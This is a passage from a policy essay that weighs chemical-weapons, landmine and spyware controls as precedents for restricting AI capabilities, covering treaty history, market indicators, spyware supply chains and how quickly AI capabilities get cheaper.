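The chemical controls depend on physical precursors. A tonne of precursor makes a limited amount of gas, and a buyer who wants more has to order again. Governments can license AI chips in a similar way, but anyone with a trained model's weights can copy them at almost no cost, so once a model is published, people who have it don't need a supplier to make more copies.

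Industry cooperation was also easier to get for chemicals. According to DESNZ, the department that administers the convention in Britain, the government consulted chemical companies there intensively before it took effect. Most chemical companies have no wish to sell weapons ingredients, which are a tiny part of their business, and an inspection can clear them of suspicion. But an AI company's main product may itself be the dangerous capability. However, only a few companies train the most advanced models, so regulators would have far fewer sites to visit than the thousands the OPCW oversees.

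The biggest difference between chemical weapons and AI is probably how easily they can be inspected. Lena Trabucco, a legal scholar writing for the Hoover Institution, points out that inspectors could count chemical stockpiles and watch their destruction, whereas algorithms leave few physical traces. An inspector who sees a company delete a model can't be sure no other copy exists. Data centres are easier to find, and Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, suggest restricting computing hardware as one way to verify an agreement. They note that the early treaties on industrial weapons never tried to stop the spread of chemistry itself, only the weapons armies made with it. They think an attempt to "bottle up" AI as a whole is unlikely to succeed.

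The general-purpose criterion might be easier to borrow. Scharre and Lamberth think rules for new technologies last longer when they focus on a weapon's intended use rather than on technical details that may change. A law could ban using any AI model to design a pathogen, for instance, without listing models that would be out of date within months. But such a law would work like the ban on chlorine bombs. It would let a court punish someone for misusing a model, but people could still download it.

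## Whether the landmine ban ended the trade, and what replaced it

Most armies had little use for poison gas, which made it easier to ban. Landmines are a harder test of the mass-market standard because they are cheap and simple to make, and many armies want them. The United States, Russia, China and India never joined the treaty that bans them, but legal trade nearly stopped anyway. Armed groups now build their own mines, and some governments that gave up mines have decided they want them again.

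An antipersonnel mine explodes when a person steps on it, touches it or comes near it. The term includes home-made devices that work this way, but not mines that only a vehicle can set off or charges that a soldier fires by remote control.

### How the trade closed

The United States suspended its exports of antipersonnel mines in October 1992. In the same month, six organisations founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL), which later won the Nobel Peace Prize. Other exporters also suspended their exports, and by the mid-1990s the trade between states had almost stopped.

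Governments began signing the Mine Ban Treaty in Ottawa in December 1997, and it took effect in March 1999. Members may not use, make, stockpile or transfer antipersonnel mines. They must destroy their stocks within four years, except for a few mines they may keep for training deminers, and clear their minefields within ten.

The trade collapsed before the treaty existed, so the treaty can't have caused the collapse, although the campaign for it may have. The treaty's contribution is easier to see in production and stockpiles. ICBL's *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025) reports that more than 50 countries have made antipersonnel mines and as many as 40 have stopped. Four of those 40 never joined the treaty: Egypt, Israel, Nepal and the United States.

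The report still lists 12 producers, all outside the treaty, but only India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea appeared to be making or developing mines. The other eight are on the list because they haven't ruled out resuming production. Singapore is one of them, even though its only known manufacturer said in 2015 that it had left the business.

Treaty members have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. ICBL estimates that the stocks of countries outside the treaty fell from about 160 million in 1999 to fewer than 50 million, but this is much less certain, because nearly the whole decline could come from a revised figure for China. ICBL once put China's stockpile at 110 million. In 2014 China said it had fewer than five million, and it isn't clear how China counted them.

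The treaty has no inspectors like those of the OPCW. The ICBL does much of the monitoring, using public records, news reports and a network of researchers. Although antipersonnel mines are easy to ship, the ICBL never conclusively documented a transfer from one state to another between 1999 and late 2024.

But it doesn't prove that there were no transfers. Iran claims to have stopped exporting mines in 1997, but deminers in Afghanistan later cleared many hundreds of Iranian mines stamped 1999 and 2000 from front lines abandoned by the Northern Alliance, a coalition that had fought the Taliban. In January 2002 Israel seized a shipment off Gaza that also contained Iranian mines. Under the mass-market standard, secret deliveries to armed groups are worse than sales to another army, and a count of transfers between states could miss such deliveries.

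### Why countries outside the treaty stopped exporting

At least nine countries outside the treaty have formally suspended exports at some point: China, India, Israel, Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Russia, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. Cuba and Vietnam have said they stopped too. None of these suspensions required a country to give up its own mines.

ICBL credits the campaign against mines and the stigma that the treaty created, much as Russell, Tegmark and Walsh in 2015 credited the ban with limiting the use of mines. Stigma probably discouraged exports. But governments that kept millions of mines for their own armies can't have found the weapon altogether repugnant, so they must have had other reasons for limiting exports as well.

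One reason exporters stopped selling mines is that they had little to lose. Mines are cheap, so they bring in little money, and a country could stop selling them while keeping as many as its army wanted. Once more than 160 states had promised under the treaty not to acquire mines, an exporter could legally supply only about 30 others, several of which made their own. The smaller market doesn't explain why governments suspended exports before the treaty, but it helps explain why they had little reason to resume them.

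A 1996 protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons also limited the trade. It lets armies use antipersonnel mines under certain conditions, but forbids its members to transfer mines to anyone except states. The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan have joined it. The protocol is closer to the mass-market standard than the Mine Ban Treaty, because it allows armies to have mines and tries to keep them from everyone else.

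A country can drop a voluntary suspension as easily as it adopted one. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines removed the United States from its list of producers in 2014, put it back in 2020 after President Trump lifted a ban on production, and removed it again in 2022 after President Biden restored the ban.

### Home-made mines

Armed groups that can't buy factory-made mines often build their own. In 2024 these improvised mines caused 2,077 of the 6,279 recorded casualties from mines and other leftover explosives, more than any other type of device, according to Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025). Armed groups have recently produced them in Colombia, Egypt, Gaza, India, Myanmar and Yemen. They are also common in the Sahel. In September 2025 a device allegedly planted by JNIM, an al-Qaeda affiliate, killed all five members of a refugee family crossing northern Togo in a donkey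 cart.

These mines are the clearest example of substitution, in which users shift to a different or home-made tool when the restricted one becomes hard to get. The casualty figures alone don't prove that the ban caused the shift, because some groups might have built their own mines even if factory-made ones had been on sale.

Evidence from Myanmar and Ukraine is more direct. Armed groups in Myanmar have built their own mines, but they also capture factory-made ones from the army. Researchers at Mine Free Myanmar found news reports and photographs of more than 60 such captures between January 2022 and September 2025. Groups that keep the factory-made mines they capture would presumably buy some if anyone were selling.

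In Ukraine, volunteers raised money online to make 10,000 mines with 3D printers, for drones to drop in front of Russian troops. In December 2024, soon after the United States had agreed to supply factory-made mines, the organisers wrote that their fighters had started making their own without waiting for the White House. Another Ukrainian organisation has apparently mass-produced mines since at least January 2025. ICBL takes these accounts of mine-making from social media posts, which may be exaggerated, and the Ukrainian government says the country doesn't produce antipersonnel mines.

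Substitution reduces a restriction's benefit but doesn't necessarily cancel it. Building a mine takes explosives, time and someone willing to risk an accident, and few armed groups could match India's plan to make 700,000 mines of a single new type. Annual casualties fell from around 25,000 in 1999 to 5,757 in 2023, according to ICBL figures reported by the news site Common Dreams (2025). They should have stayed about the same if home-made mines had fully replaced factory-made ones. The 1999 figure is presumably a rough estimate, while the 2023 figure counts recorded cases, so the real fall may have been smaller. Mine clearance and the end of several wars must have helped too.

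Home-made mines also show a weakness in the five market indicators, which don't count mines that people build for their own use. A restriction can therefore appear to have closed a market when production has moved into workshops. To judge a restriction fairly, we also have to count the substitutes.

### Factory-made mines since 2020

Factory-made mines caused 1,540 casualties in 2024, three times as many as in 2020 and the most in any year since 2011.

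Much of this increase probably has little to do with trade. Myanmar had more casualties from mines and leftover explosives than any other country in 2024, and its army makes its own mines. Russia, which has used mines extensively in Ukraine since invading in 2022, also makes its own. Both countries are failures by the prohibition standard, but neither had to buy mines. Casualties can also rise long after anyone has laid or sold a mine. In Syria they rose by more than 50% in 2025, to 1,602, as people returned home after the fall of Assad, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026).

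The American transfers to Ukraine are better evidence of a change in the trade. On November 20, 2024, Human Rights Watch (2024) credited the treaty with a "virtual end to transfers" of antipersonnel mines. On the same day, the United States announced that it would send some to Ukraine, which had asked for them. It announced a second delivery on December 2 and didn't disclose the type or number of mines in either delivery. President Zelensky called the mines "essential" for stopping Russian assaults. At least 29 countries and the European Union expressed concern, partly because Ukraine, as a member of the treaty, had promised not to acquire such mines.

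This was the first transfer between states that ICBL had documented since it began its annual reports in 1999. It ended a suspension that had lasted 32 years, though the Biden administration described it as a "limited exception". A delivery from one government to another doesn't put mines on the mass market, but it makes it harder for the United States to object when other governments do the same.

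Iran has gone further towards open selling. In August 2025 its defence ministry's export centre was advertising two types of mine that jump into the air before exploding, although Iran claims to have left the trade in 1997. ICBL doesn't name a buyer, so the advertising doesn't show that Iran has sold any.

In December 2025 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, also cancelled Biden's limits on where American forces could use mines. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) notes that until then the United States had largely behaved like a member of the treaty. The country had not exported, used or produced new mines, apart from the transfers to Ukraine and one use in Afghanistan in 2002.

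### Five countries leave the treaty

In March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the treaty. They wrote that military threats to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had increased significantly, and that their forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice". Finland's prime minister announced in April that his country would prepare to leave too. He said Finland faced no immediate military threat but wanted to be able to prepare for one.

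Russia never joined the treaty and has about 26.5 million antipersonnel mines. The countries that left reasoned that if Russia invaded, it could use mines freely while they could not. They also couldn't wait for an invasion before leaving, because a member can't complete its withdrawal while it is at war. Ukraine tried to get around this rule in July 2025 by declaring that it had suspended the treaty. The other members rejected this in December because the treaty has no provision for suspension.

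However, senior officers in three of the five countries had recently said they didn't need mines. In January 2024 the commander of Latvia's armed forces said that more modern weapons could do the same job, that mines were ineffective against mechanised infantry, and that guarding minefields around the clock would take too many people. Estonia's commander told a parliamentary committee in December 2024 that there was "currently no need" to withdraw from the treaty. The Finnish military had said in 2022 that it did not consider mines a critical capability.

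Estonia's defence minister recommended withdrawal only three months after the commander's statement. The usefulness of mines can't have changed much in that time, but the government's view of the threat may have. Leaving may also have been meant to show Russia that these countries were serious about defending themselves. Either reason could hold even if the army didn't think mines were essential.

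Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the treaty on December 27, 2025, followed by Finland on January 10, 2026, and Poland on February 20. They were the first countries to withdraw. Lebanon joined in 2026, and the treaty now has 162 members.

Poland's deputy defence minister, Paweł Zalewski, told Reuters in December 2025 that he wanted mines in "large quantities as soon as possible" and that Ukraine was also a priority, which raised the possibility of exports. Early reports mentioned about one million mines, but by November 2026 Poland was planning to acquire nearly 15 million from its own manufacturers, according to the mine-clearance organisation Norwegian People's Aid, quoted in Teknisk Ukeblad's *Mørkt år for minerydding* (2026). That would be the second-largest known stockpile in the world, after Russia's. Finland plans to produce one million mines from 2028, and Lithuania also intends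 to start making them.

The charity Humanity & Inclusion, which credits the treaty with "drying up the landmine market", warned that new production would make mines easier to buy. A Polish factory that supplies only the Polish army would make mines easier to buy only if Poland later exported them, or if someone stole or captured them. Many of the Kalashnikovs used in small wars were also first made for armies and their allies.

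ICBL's annual report, *Landmine Monitor 2026*, recorded at least 6,929 casualties from mines and leftover explosives in 2025, about 10% more than the year before. Russia, Ukraine, Myanmar, North Korea and Iran had recently used antipersonnel mines, as had armed groups in 12 countries. The mine-clearance organisation MAG warns in *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026) that growing use of improvised mines is worsening contamination in areas where it is already dense.

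### The market before and after 2022

The five market indicators give the following picture for factory-made antipersonnel mines:

| Market indicator | Before 2022 | Since 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers | About a dozen possible producers, almost none exporting | The United States has supplied Ukraine, Iran has advertised exports, and Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to produce |
| Buyers | No documented transfers between states from 1999 | Ukraine has received American mines; Poland plans to buy from its own industry |
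| Price | Cheap to make, but no open market price | No clear change |
| Skill required | Low, once someone has the mine | Still low, and drones can now drop mines from a distance |
| Openness of sale | Almost closed, even to governments | Slightly more open to governments, still closed to the public |

The ban was already incomplete as a prohibition before 2022. Myanmar's army had used mines every year since ICBL's reports began, and several countries had kept millions of them. But the restrictions did keep factory-made mines off the mass market, and largely still do. Private buyers have no open market where they can order one. The changes since 2022 have mostly been in the mines that governments make and give to each other.

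Home-made mines would score much worse. Many groups can make them cheaply, though making one takes more skill than laying a factory-made mine. There is little sign that they are sold openly, but groups that can build mines don't need to buy them.

### Two lessons to test on AI

The mine trade ended even though the United States, Russia and China stayed out of the treaty. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to restrict AI capabilities but doubts that the great powers will agree to a ban. Ending the trade only required those countries to stop supplying mines to others, which they could do without signing the treaty or giving up their own.

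They also gave up very little income. An AI company that stopped selling its best models abroad might lose a large part of its revenue, so its government would be under much more pressure to allow the sales. A few uncooperative producers didn't reopen the mine market, but a single uncooperative country might be enough to undo a restriction on AI, because people anywhere can copy a model published there.

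Restrictions can also weaken quickly when governments feel threatened. The first three countries to leave the Mine Ban Treaty did so about nine months after their defence ministers recommended leaving, and the United States made an exception to a 32-year-old policy with one announcement. A restriction that has lasted for decades may not have faced a serious threat yet. A government that feared falling behind a rival's military AI might drop its own restrictions just as fast.

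Reopening a market for mines still takes time, because someone has to build or restart the factories. Finland doesn't plan to produce any until 2028. If the threat from Russia recedes, Finland and Poland could rejoin the treaty and destroy their new mines, as other members have done with more than 55 million old ones. But if a government lifted a ban on publishing AI model weights during a crisis, a developer with a finished model could release them the same day, and restoring the ban afterwards wouldn't remove the copies people had already downloaded.

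## Whether controls have contained the market for spyware

Spyware resembles AI more closely than landmines or nerve gas do. It is software, so copying it costs almost nothing. It is also dual use, because police use it to read drug traffickers' messages and governments have used it against journalists and political opponents. The governments that restrict spyware also buy the most of it.

Spyware gives someone remote access to a phone or computer to watch its user. The best-known product, Pegasus, made by the Israeli company NSO Group, can copy a phone's contents and turn the phone into a recording device. Since 2013 governments have tried to contain the market with export licences, blacklists, sanctions and voluntary codes. Products like Pegasus are still expensive, and nearly all the known clients are government agencies, but the number of governments with access has kept growing. Anyone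 can also buy cruder spyware online to watch a spouse.

### From a software flaw to a government client

A remote attack on an up-to-date phone usually starts with a flaw that the manufacturer doesn't know about. One flaw is rarely enough, because phones have several layers of protection. The first might let an attacker into a messaging app, the second out of the app and into the rest of the phone, and the third into the core of the operating system. An exploit chain uses these flaws one after another. The most valuable chains are "zero-click", meaning the victim doesn't have to open a link or do anything else.

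*Mythical Beasts* (Roberts, Graham and Renwick-Archibold, 2026), a study for the Atlantic Council think tank, describes how spyware reaches a government. A researcher finds a flaw and sells it to a broker, who may sell it to another broker. A vendor such as NSO buys the pieces it can't make itself, combines them with the program that collects the phone's data, and sells the finished product to a government directly or through a reseller. Resellers often add training and technical support, and some have run front companies to ship the product.

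Vendors sell spyware more like a subscription than a weapon. Contracts commonly limit how many phones a client can monitor at once. Clients also need updates, because each time Apple or Google fixes a flaw the spyware relies on, the vendor has to find another or the spyware stops working on updated phones.

This dependence gives vendors some of the control that AI companies have under structured access. In 2025 the vendor Paragon cut ties with the Italian government, reportedly for breaking a contract that forbade targeting journalists and activists. NSO says it doesn't know whom its clients target and ends contracts when it learns of abuse. But court documents suggest that NSO operated Pegasus itself (Panagiotopoulos 2026, *Will NSO's US Lobbying Pay Off Under Trump?*). In December 2026 the Polish prime minister, Donald Tusk, alleged that NSO had access to Pegasus data, which the company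 has always denied (Starks 2026, *Polish prime minister Donald Tusk alleges NSO Group access to eavesdropping*). If the allegations are right, NSO could have noticed abuses much earlier than it admits.

Vendors don't fully control how clients use their spyware. The head of the Italian vendor Memento Labs said one of its clients had misused outdated versions of its spyware. Old versions can still work on phones without the latest updates.

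### Sellers and buyers

The second edition of *Mythical Beasts* (Graham, Roberts and Bansal 2025), an earlier report from the same project, identified 561 entities in 46 countries that had taken part in the spyware market between 1992 and 2024. The first edition, a year before, had identified 435 in 42 countries. These counts include individuals and investors as well as companies. Of the 130 entities that the second edition added, 55 were individuals, 34 were investors and only four were vendors. The first edition had listed 49 vendors, so the number of companies selling spyware grew much more slowly than the total number of entities.

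Some of the growth also came from better research. Only 43 of the 130 additions were established in 2024. Ten resellers in Mexico had operated since at least 2011 but were missing from the first edition.

The researchers worked from company registries, news reports, court records and leaked documents. When they found no sign that a company had closed, they counted it as active in 2024, which may make the market look bigger than it is. But registries in Israel, India and the United Arab Emirates give out little or no information, so the researchers have probably missed companies there. They describe their data as a sample of the market.

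The best estimates of the number of buyers come from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. In 2023 it said that more than 80 countries had bought spyware over the previous decade, according to The Record's *More than 80 countries have purchased spyware, British cyber agency warns*. In April 2026 it estimated that about 100 countries had access to spyware and other intrusion tools that could be used against British devices, according to Michigan Public's *What we know about how the U.S. government uses spyware* (2026). Because the second estimate covers access rather than purchases, the increase may not mean that 20 more countries became customers. The 2023 assessment drew partly on classified intelligence, which outsiders can't check.

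Victims live in even more countries. In October 2026 Apple warned users in 99 countries that spyware had targeted them, which brought the number of countries where it has sent such warnings to more than 150, according to *Apple notifications alert victims in 99 countries about mercenary spyware infections* (Starks, 2026). These figures are weak evidence of the number of buyers, because one government can target phones in many countries.

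### What spyware costs

Vendors rarely publish prices, so the evidence comes from leaks and government contracts. In 2016 The New York Times reported that NSO charged $500,000 for installation and $650,000 to spy on ten iPhones, or about $115,000 per phone including installation. A leaked 2022 offer for Predator, a rival product from a group of companies called Intellexa, listed a price of €8 million for a package that could infect ten phones at a time. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) signed a one-year, $2 million contract with Paragon in 2024 for an unspecified product. These packages differ too much to show a price trend, but they give no sign that spyware is getting cheap.

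The trend is clearer for exploits. In 2015 the broker Zerodium advertised up to $500,000 for a way to take over an iPhone remotely. By 2019 it offered up to $2 million for a zero-click version, and in 2024 another broker, Crowdfense, offered between $5 million and $7 million. These are advertised maximums, and researchers may receive much less. Even so, they are far above the $150 to $8,000 that ordinary criminals paid for exploits on the underground market described earlier.

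Intermediaries raise the price further. Industry insiders told Roberts and colleagues that each broker typically adds 10–15% to the price of an exploit. A $1 million exploit that passes through three brokers would then cost between $1.33 million and $1.52 million. The estimate comes from anonymous participants in a roundtable, so it is rough. A better-documented markup is the nearly $1.5 million that a reseller added to the price of Pegasus when it sold the spyware to Poland's anticorruption bureau.

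The brokers who help vendors reach new countries can therefore also price some governments out. But exploits are probably expensive mainly because phones are hard to hack. Apple has introduced Lockdown Mode for people at high risk, and in 2025 it announced a memory protection for the iPhone 17 designed partly to stop spyware. Operation Zero, a Russian broker outside the reach of Western export licences, offered up to $20 million for phone exploits in 2023. If Western controls were the main reason for high prices, a Russian buyer shouldn't have had to offer so much.

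### Export licences

In 2013 the countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls on weapons and dual-use goods, added intrusion software to their control lists. A vendor in a member country now needs its government's permission to sell spyware abroad. *The Key Challenges of Governing Commercial Spyware* (Korzak, 2026) calls this the first multilateral attempt to regulate spyware directly.

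Export licensing rules can hurt a company that ignores them. German prosecutors investigated the vendor FinFisher for exporting spyware without a licence, and it filed for insolvency in 2022. But Korzak points out that other companies have replaced early vendors such as FinFisher.

Licensing also restricts sales only if the government is willing to refuse a licence. Israel isn't a member of Wassenaar but has its own licensing system, and it has approved sales of Pegasus to Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Azerbaijan and Rwanda. Governments publish too little about their decisions for anyone to count the sales they have stopped. The number of countries with spyware has grown since 2013, but it might have grown faster without licences.

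Vendors and buyers have also found ways around trade rules. The Israeli vendor Quadream set up a reseller in 2017 to promote its products outside Israel and bypass the European Union's export controls. Bangladesh bans trade with Israel, but in 2018 it obtained Israeli surveillance technology through resellers in Hungary and Thailand. In 2021 it bought from Passitora, an Intellexa reseller, through a Swiss broker operating from the British Virgin Islands.

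Spyware companies also change their names. Passitora was formerly WS WiSpear, and the Italian vendor Hacking Team became Memento Labs. The Israeli vendor Candiru has had several names and is now Saito Tech. Graham and colleagues found that companies were still changing their names and moving between jurisdictions in 2024. These changes make it harder for officials to tell who is behind a licence application, or whether a government contractor is linked to a blacklisted company.

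### The American crackdown

The United States went further than other countries. In November 2021 it put NSO and Candiru on the Entity List, a trade blacklist that makes it hard for American companies to supply them. It added four Intellexa companies in 2023.

NSO wants to get off the list. It spent at least $7.6 million on lobbying in the United States between 2020 and 2024, according to Panagiotopoulos, and in late 2025 it hired David Friedman, a former ambassador and friend of President Trump, as its chairman. But the blacklist hasn't stopped people from using Pegasus. The Citizen Lab's *Targeting Democracy* (2026) reports that someone used it that year to hack the phone of Vladan Đokić, the rector of the University of Belgrade, who supports Serbia's student protest movement.

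Another gap in the listing is that it covers only foreign companies. NSO announced in 2025 that American investors had acquired it, though its current ownership is unclear. Panagiotopoulos thinks the listing could become redundant if NSO becomes an American company.

President Biden's executive order of March 2023 targeted demand by prohibiting federal agencies from buying commercial spyware that poses a significant security risk to the United States or that foreign governments might misuse. The order led the Biden administration to suspend ICE's contract with Paragon in 2024 while it checked whether the contract complied. The prospect of American approval may have influenced Paragon even earlier. The company had asked which allied countries the United States wouldn't object to it selling to, and reportedly had a list of about 35.

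In 2024 the Treasury sanctioned Intellexa's founder, Tal Dilian, along with several associates and companies. The sanctions froze their assets in the United States and generally barred Americans from doing business with them. The security company Recorded Future saw activity by Intellexa's Predator spyware fall after the sanctions and public exposure, but in September 2024 it reported that the activity had resumed on new infrastructure. This is some of the best evidence that a control directly affected spyware use, and it suggests that the effect lasted only a few months.

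### WhatsApp's lawsuit

Another restriction came from a private company's lawsuit. WhatsApp sued NSO for using its service to infect phones with Pegasus, and in May 2025 a jury awarded WhatsApp about $167 million in punitive damages. That October, a judge cut the award to $4 million but barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp's users (Kovacs, 2025, *NSO Ordered to Stop Hacking WhatsApp, but Damages Cut to $4 Million*). NSO has appealed.

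The injunction against NSO probably matters more than the $4 million in damages, which is about half of what the company has spent on American lobbying. But the injunction applies to only one route into a phone, and a vendor can look for flaws in other apps. The lawsuit also produced documents about how Pegasus works, which regulators might never have obtained through a voluntary code.

### When the regulator is a customer

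The American restrictions have since weakened. The Trump administration reinstated ICE's Paragon contract in August 2025, although procurement records show that it was closed out in January 2026. In April ICE's acting director confirmed, without naming the product, that he had approved the use of spyware against terrorist groups and fentanyl traffickers. He said the agency complied with Biden's order, which is still in force.

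In December 2025 the Treasury lifted sanctions on three people associated with Intellexa. It said they had taken steps to separate themselves from the group, according to Insurance Journal's *US Lifts Sanctions on Trio Accused of Work on 'Predator' Spyware* (2026). Two months later a Greek court convicted one of them in connection with the abuse of Predator in Greece.

Korzak thinks governments' conflict of interest is one of the main obstacles to controlling spyware. Governments decide whether a company can export, but they may also want to buy its product, protect a domestic industry or keep their own surveillance secret. Encrypted messaging has made older forms of interception less effective, so demand is unlikely to disappear. A ban would also most disadvantage countries that can't build their own spyware, which is similar to the complaint that nuclear restrictions privilege nuclear states.

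The conflict of interest also exposes a weakness in the mass-market standard, which assumes that keeping a capability from the general public removes much of the danger. Most of the people who have used Pegasus against journalists and opposition politicians worked for governments, and the controls allow sales to governments. A restriction can therefore keep spyware off the mass market and still do very little to protect these victims.

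### The Pall Mall Process

Britain and France launched the Pall Mall Process in 2024 to develop common rules for commercial hacking tools. Its *Code of Practice for States*, agreed in April 2025, defines proliferation as uncontrolled spread that significantly widens access and the potential for irresponsible use. This definition is close to the mass-market standard, though the code also covers irresponsible use by governments. It recommends that states license exports only to a specific user for a lawful purpose, and consider excluding irresponsible vendors from government contracts.

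The code is voluntary, and 27 countries have signed it. Israel and India, where many vendors are based, aren't taking part, as Panagiotopoulos (2026) notes in *Can the Pall Mall Process Curb Spyware Abuse?* The legal scholar Fionnuala Ní Aoláin told him that the process might normalise spyware by treating its use as something to manage.

A Ukrainian study found little evidence that any signatory of the code had changed its behaviour, according to Cybersecurity Tech Accord's *International Cybersecurity Thermometer inches higher in 2026*. Spyware companies or their infrastructure remained in seven of the signatory countries, including the United States, France and Germany. The code allows a spyware industry to exist, so this isn't necessarily a violation. The signatories have no common system for reporting what they have done, so outsiders can't tell whether a government is following the code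 closely or ignoring it.

In November 2026 the Pall Mall Process added guidelines for companies. Under these, vendors should vet customers, build in technical safeguards, monitor for abuse, and stop sales and support when there is a credible risk of serious misuse. Martin (2026) reported in *Britain, France set out first guidelines for commercial hacking firms* that 14 of the 43 countries represented at the meeting endorsed the guidelines, including the United States. Companies that ignore them face no penalties. Starks (2026) reported in *Industry guidelines for offensive cyber tools unveiled through international Pall Mall Process* that campaigners had wanted mandatory kill switches.

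It is too early to measure the guidelines' effect. They would have more force if governments refused to buy from companies that broke them, since spyware vendors have few other customers.

### Does American money help or hurt?

In Graham and colleagues' data, the number of American investors rose from 11 to 31 in 2024, giving the United States more than any other country. The Record's *US investors in spyware firms nearly tripled in 2024* lists 26 investors in Israel and 12 in Italy. These figures don't measure how much each investor invested.

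Graham and colleagues argue that this money undermines American policy. Their best example is Integrity Partners, an American company that invested in Saito Tech (formerly Candiru) in early 2025, while Saito Tech was on the Entity List. The listing restricted what Americans could supply to Saito Tech but apparently didn't stop them from funding it.

*Good News* (Uren, 2025) argues that American investment gives the U.S. government leverage over spyware companies. An investor who hopes for federal contracts has a reason to prevent abuse, and sanctions could wipe out much of a company's value. Uren defends Paragon, which the American firm AE Industrial Partners bought in 2024, because the company vetted its clients and dropped Italy over abuse of its spyware. But the vetting hadn't prevented the abuse. WhatsApp found more than 90 users targeted by Paragon's spyware, and Paragon acted only after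 the targeting became public.

Uren is probably right that American investors have more to lose from American sanctions than foreign investors do, and NSO's lobbying suggests that access to the American market is valuable. But so far the investments have helped the vendors more than they have increased American control over them. Sanctions and market access give the government leverage only if it is prepared to use them, and Uren acknowledged in 2025 that he had seen no convincing evidence that the Trump administration cared enough to do so. The administration has since lifted sanctions on the three Intellexa associates. According to Michigan Public, AE Industrial Partners stopped responding when Senator Ron Wyden's staff tried to arrange a briefing.

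### Stalkerware is already a mass market

Stalkerware is spyware sold to private customers, often people who want to watch a partner or former partner. Its sellers commonly advertise it as a way to monitor children or employees. The customer usually needs a few minutes with the victim's phone to unlock it and install an app. The app then runs out of sight and can send back messages, photographs and the phone's location. Installing it requires no expensive exploit chain, because the customer already has the passcode.

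The security company Kaspersky detected 195 stalkerware apps in 2023 and found stalkerware on the phones of about 31,000 of its users. The real number of victims must be much higher, since most people don't use Kaspersky. Stalkerware subscriptions typically cost tens of dollars a month.

| Market indicator | High-end spyware | Stalkerware |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers | Around 50 known vendors, some now closed | Many; Kaspersky detected 195 apps in 2023 |
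| Buyers | Government agencies in up to about 100 countries | Probably tens of thousands of private customers or more |
| Price | Hundreds of thousands to millions of dollars | Often tens of dollars a month |
| Skill required | Fairly low for the client, since vendors provide training and support | Low, but the customer usually needs the unlocked phone |
| Openness of sale | Private deals, often under export licence | Public websites |

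High-end spyware is off the mass market, but it has spread too widely for the controls to count as successful nonproliferation. Stalkerware is still on the mass market by nearly every indicator. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission banned the company behind the stalkerware app SpyFone from the surveillance business, but journalists later linked the company to a new app called SpyTrac. Shutting down one seller does little when the product is easy to make and customers can find another seller with a web search.

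Whether controls have contained the market for spyware depends on how we define the capability. An abusive husband can already buy software that secretly reads someone's messages, but he almost certainly can't buy a tool that hacks a stranger's phone from another country. The difficulty of finding the security flaws that such a tool needs explains this difference at least as much as the law does.

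### If AI makes flaws cheaper to find

That difficulty may not last. The Pall Mall code predicted in 2025 that AI would probably make hacking tools more available and harder to monitor, while also helping defenders. In April 2026 Richard Horne, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, spoke of a "perfect storm" of AI and geopolitical tensions, according to NCC Group's *CYBERUK AI announcement* (2026). AI was a key topic when the Pall Mall countries met in November, and the French foreign ministry warned at the meeting that "any actor" could already buy the ability to break into a phone undetected. That seems exaggerated, given what such tools cost and who is known to buy them, but it would become more plausible if exploits became cheap.

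Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* reports that Britain's data protection regulator has advised organisations to use several layers of defence. The extra layers give them more time to fix one flaw before an AI tool finds a way through the next layer. These warnings and advice don't measure how much AI has lowered the cost of a phone exploit. The PHP flaws found in 2026 are more direct evidence that widely available models can help experts find serious flaws, but taking over a web server is a different problem from silently hacking an updated iPhone.

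AI could also make spyware more expensive to maintain. Suppose that an exploit chain needs three flaws, and that each independently has a 90% chance of going unfixed for another month. The whole chain then has about a 73% chance of surviving the month. If Apple used AI to find flaws faster and cut each one's chance to 50%, the chain's chance would fall to 12.5%. The vendor would have to repair it almost every month, so spyware might not get cheaper even if flaws did. The effect would depend largely on whether Apple and Google got access to the best flaw-finding models before the vendors did.

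Phones that no longer receive updates wouldn't get the fixes, so AI could make remote spyware cheap to use against people with old phones while it stayed expensive to use against everyone else.

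## How long AI capabilities stay expensive and scarce

Spyware that can break into an up-to-date phone has stayed expensive for more than a decade, but AI capabilities get cheap much faster. In 2026 open-weight models matched the test scores of the best closed ones after roughly three to seven months, so a company can't count on much more delay than that just by keeping its own weights private. A restriction could extend that delay, but only if it also slowed the other developers who publish their models.

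### What makes a capability cheaper

Better training methods and data let a developer reach the same ability with less computation. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on different combinations of the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data had cut the computation needed 12-fold, and better model designs had cut it 3.7-fold. If the two gains multiply, a developer in 2025 needed about a 44th of the computation needed in 2019. Each model used at most 10^19 FLOP, a minute fraction of a frontier training run, so the figures may not hold at full scale. But the methods and datasets were all public, so anyone could have used them even if the weights of the best models had been kept secret.

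Chips improve too, though more slowly. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Our latest work* that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Much of that growth came from buying more chips, which doesn't make a task cheaper. The ratio of the two figures, about 1.8, is a better guide to how much more useful each unit of computing power became.

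In distillation, a developer collects a large model's answers to many questions and trains a smaller model to answer in the same way. The smaller model costs less to run because it has fewer parameters. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published several small models trained on about 800,000 examples, most of them produced with its large model R1.

Structured access doesn't prevent distillation, because anyone who can buy a model's answers can train a smaller model on them. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. A company can close such accounts, but it can't stop selling answers without giving up its business. It has more control over which answers it sells. If the service refuses to help with pathogens, the copied answers won't contain that help, though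 the smaller model may still get better at general reasoning.

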